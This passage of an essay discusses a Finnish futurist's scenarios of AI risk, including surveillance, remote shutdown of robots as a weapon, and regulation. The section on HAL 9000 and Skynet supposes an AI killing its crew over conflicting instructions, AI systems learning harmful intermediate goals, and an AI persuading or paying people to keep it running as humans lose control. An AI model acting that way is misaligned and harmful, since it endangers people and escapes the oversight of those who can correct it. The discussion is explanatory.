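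The study's "Green world" is a democracy that depends even more on robots, but the robots don't monitor people or try to influence their behaviour. The contrast is slightly too simple, because democracies can also misuse data. It also leaves out changes of government. Data that a company collects under a democratic government still exists if an authoritarian one takes over, which is a good reason to limit collection early. Hiltunen didn't make this point, but it would strengthen her argument.

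### Propaganda and hijacked robots

Hiltunen's work on propaganda is older than ChatGPT. The abstract of her 2022 article on influence operations, in the Journal of Information Warfare, discusses how the internet and social media gave such operations new channels and a wider audience, but it doesn't discuss AI. She didn't talk about AI-made propaganda or fraud in the Aalto interview either. The interview covered AI only briefly, so the omission is weak evidence of how serious she thinks those risks are.

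The 2025 study has more on military and hostile uses of AI, mainly in the form of robots. An enemy could stop exports of robots, chips and software updates, or a manufacturer could disable the machines remotely. Someone could also take control of a robotic car and drive it into people. Hiltunen's column about turning cars into weapons covered a similar subject. In the Green world, a robot infected with a virus might give elderly nursing home residents the wrong medicine.

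The study lists qualities to consider in a weapon, including accuracy, speed and an adjustable effect. Remote shutdown does well on all three because it affects only the target country's machines and works at once, and the attacker can reverse it if the other side gives in.

The Green world is the more pleasant society but also the more vulnerable to losing its robots. It has an ageing population and too few workers, so an attack on its robots could bring everything to a standstill and, at worst, raise the death rate as food production and health care falter. In the Black world, losing the robots makes unrest worse but may help citizens remove their authoritarian leader. Hiltunen and colleagues suggest that the country make and maintain more of its own robots and software, print spare parts and reuse components. They also note that an import ban would barely affect a country with outdated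 technology.

### The case for slow rules

When Viippola asked whether it was good to have regulation now, Hiltunen answered, "Definitely, definitely." She expected AI to become able to do many things, including some that "we don't really want to see", so she thought it was important to consider laws and limits now. She held this view despite knowing that the European Union has a reputation for being slow and fond of limits while the United States and China move fast.

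Her one concrete example was a rule on what information about Europeans anyone may use. That is a sensible place to start, because a limit on collecting pulse readings would still work as software changed, while a detailed rule about the chatbots of 2025 may be useless by 2035. It is also much easier to stop a company from collecting data than to get the data back.

The main objection to regulation is that complying with rules takes money and time. If European companies have to follow strict rules and their rivals don't, Europeans may buy their AI from abroad. Hiltunen's research makes this objection more serious, because a country that depends on foreign robots is exposed to the remote shutdown she and her colleagues describe. If regulation destroyed Europe's AI industry, Europe would have less control over its machines, even with better privacy rules.

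A law can avoid part of this problem by applying to everything sold in Europe, so that American and Chinese companies face the same costs if they want European customers. But European companies would still be at a disadvantage elsewhere, and the law wouldn't constrain a foreign army or dictatorship. Hiltunen didn't discuss the difficult question of how much competitiveness she would give up for safety.

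Arno Solin, a machine-learning researcher at Aalto University, doubts that rules can steer AI development at all. He gave his views in the university's podcast *Uhkaako tekoäly ihmiskuntaa kuten scifissä?* ("Does AI threaten humanity as in sci-fi?"), posted in March 2026. He mentioned AI researchers winning several of "this year's" Nobel prizes, which suggests that he recorded it in late 2024.

Solin compared the global competition to a race of headless chickens, most of which are at least running in the same direction. If anyone met to agree on rules, he expected it to be Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, with their yachts side by side in the Bahamas, rather than the United Nations. He also joked that EU lawmakers could have read Isaac Asimov before writing the AI Act, because his fictional laws of robotics are short and easy to understand.

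He said that developers can put a hidden watermark in AI-generated text and pictures, but that nobody can rely on all of them to do it. He concluded that people will have to learn to live with not always knowing whether a machine made something.

Hiltunen is more hopeful about international agreements, and on The Futurists she counted the CFC ban as a success. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. A company whose business depends on predicting its customers has no easy replacement for their data, so it has more reason to resist. Solin's doubts are a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but a weaker one against a law with inspections and fines, because such a law doesn't depend on everyone behaving well.

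### Fire drills for AI

Hiltunen doesn't expect laws to prevent every bad outcome, and she advises companies to study the futures they fear. She said that bad futures usually have a greater impact than good ones, and that people who have thought about them can try to avert them or reduce the damage. She gave the example of fire drills, which reduce casualties when there is a fire.

Her example of a bad scenario that proved useful was political. A fellow futurist had asked for scenarios about the next four years of the Trump administration, and Hiltunen sent two. In one, the United States and Russia formed a coalition that also included North Korea. The response was roughly "come on, what are you thinking about?" By the time of the interview, she thought one of the two was "almost already happening". Her story is a fair reason not to dismiss a scenario because it sounds absurd. But "almost"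 is vague, and she didn't mention anyone acting differently because of the scenario.

Fire drills work partly because people know what smoke means and the right response is nearly always to leave the building, but AI may fail in ways that nobody has seen before. Hiltunen and colleagues concede that the range of results from their method is limited by what its users can imagine. Only four people, all co-authors, tested it, and only on the combination of robots and internal security. They thought a larger group with more time would probably have produced different results.

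Companies also have to decide how much preparation is worth paying for. Suppose a drill costs €5,000 a year and would halve the damage from a €10 million disaster. It pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is more than one in a thousand each year. For fires, a company can get a rough figure from an insurer. For AI, Korhonen argued in *Tekoälyjen uhat ja mahdollisuudet maailman kuvajaisina* ("The threats and opportunities of AIs as reflections of the world", 2018) that nobody could reliably assess how likely the popular scenarios were, from mass unemployment to destruction by superintelligent machines. Some AI failures have become easier to study since then, but a company still can't look up the odds of an unprecedented one.

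The analogy is strongest when the response doesn't depend on the cause. A hospital can practise working for a day without its AI systems, and this will help whether they later become unavailable because of a software bug, an attack or a supplier switching off the service. Such a drill is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if nobody knows how likely an outage is.

Practice works much less well for the future that seemed to frighten Hiltunen most in the interview. Companies and governments can collect a little more data every year without any single event that alerts people to the danger, and by the time people want to escape, they may have no way to do so. Early limits on data are more useful against this.

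### HAL 9000 and Skynet

Science fiction is one source of bad scenarios, and Hiltunen takes it seriously. In *Imagining Futures*, a keynote summary, she stressed that fiction and scientific innovation influence each other. Solin agrees to some extent, since he says science fiction still gives him ideas for his research. But he finds some of its threats much more realistic than others.

Solin considered HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, fairly realistic. HAL has instructions to report truthfully and in full, and also to keep the purpose of the mission secret. It can't do both once the crew start asking questions, and it tries to solve the problem by killing them. Solin thought developers might soon have to deal with conflicts of this kind, though he compared them to bugs in code rather than moral struggles. They often appear only in the finished product, when engineers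 combine parts that worked separately.

He found Skynet, the military AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, far less plausible, though he saw some truth in the idea. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for completing a task, and the system can pick up intermediate goals that nobody gave it. For example, a robot rewarded for getting from A to B may first learn to stand up. In principle, an intermediate goal could also harm people.

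But Solin argued that an AI would need to run its own data centres, make its own spare parts and do all the maintenance before it had even a theoretical motive to get rid of people. He called this complete science fiction for the time being. He also complained that robots in films are unrealistically reliable and hardly ever crash or do something stupid.

His argument is a good reason to doubt that machines will rise up and leave no humans alive, at least until robots can do all that work. It gives less reason to doubt smaller disasters. HAL harms its crew because its instructions were badly designed, and it has no plan to manage alone afterwards. People could also lose control of an AI that still needed them to replace its chips, if it could persuade or pay them to do it. This possibility is more pressing now because AI agents have become far more capable since Solin spoke, even though data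 centres still depend on human workers.

In the Aalto interview, the dangers Hiltunen described come from people who misuse AI. She didn't discuss humans losing control to AI itself. The hijacked robots in the 2025 study also obey a human enemy. Her novel about an AI that reads minds and alters dreams is closer to the subject, but it is fiction from before ChatGPT. It is unclear from these sources whether she considers such a loss of control likely.

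### Doing right before making money

When Viippola asked at the end of the interview whether she wanted to add anything, Hiltunen described herself as a middle-aged and somewhat angry woman and asked people to "always remember the moral". She wanted them to do what is right for other people, animals and the environment rather than whatever makes money, and she hoped her old university programme would teach students to discuss such questions.

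Hiltunen was talking about the world's problems in general, including climate change and inequality, but her appeal also applies to AI. Her concern for the environment fits her complaint about AI's energy use, water use and waste, which a privacy law would not reduce. The appeal also applies to decisions that are legal but harmful, such as selling a surveillance system to a government that will use it against its critics.

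Regulation can partly fix a weakness of relying on conscience. If one company refuses to sell the system and a rival sells it instead, the government still gets it and the company that refused loses money. A law that binds both companies removes the rival's advantage. But people have to care enough to pass and enforce laws, so Hiltunen has good reason to want both conscience and regulation.

AI can make it harder to see who is responsible for a decision. Korhonen wrote that technology can conceal who holds power, and a manager who chose an algorithm can use "the algorithm decided" as an excuse. Hiltunen replied "Yeah, definitely not" when Viippola said that people can't leave the moral discussion to AI.
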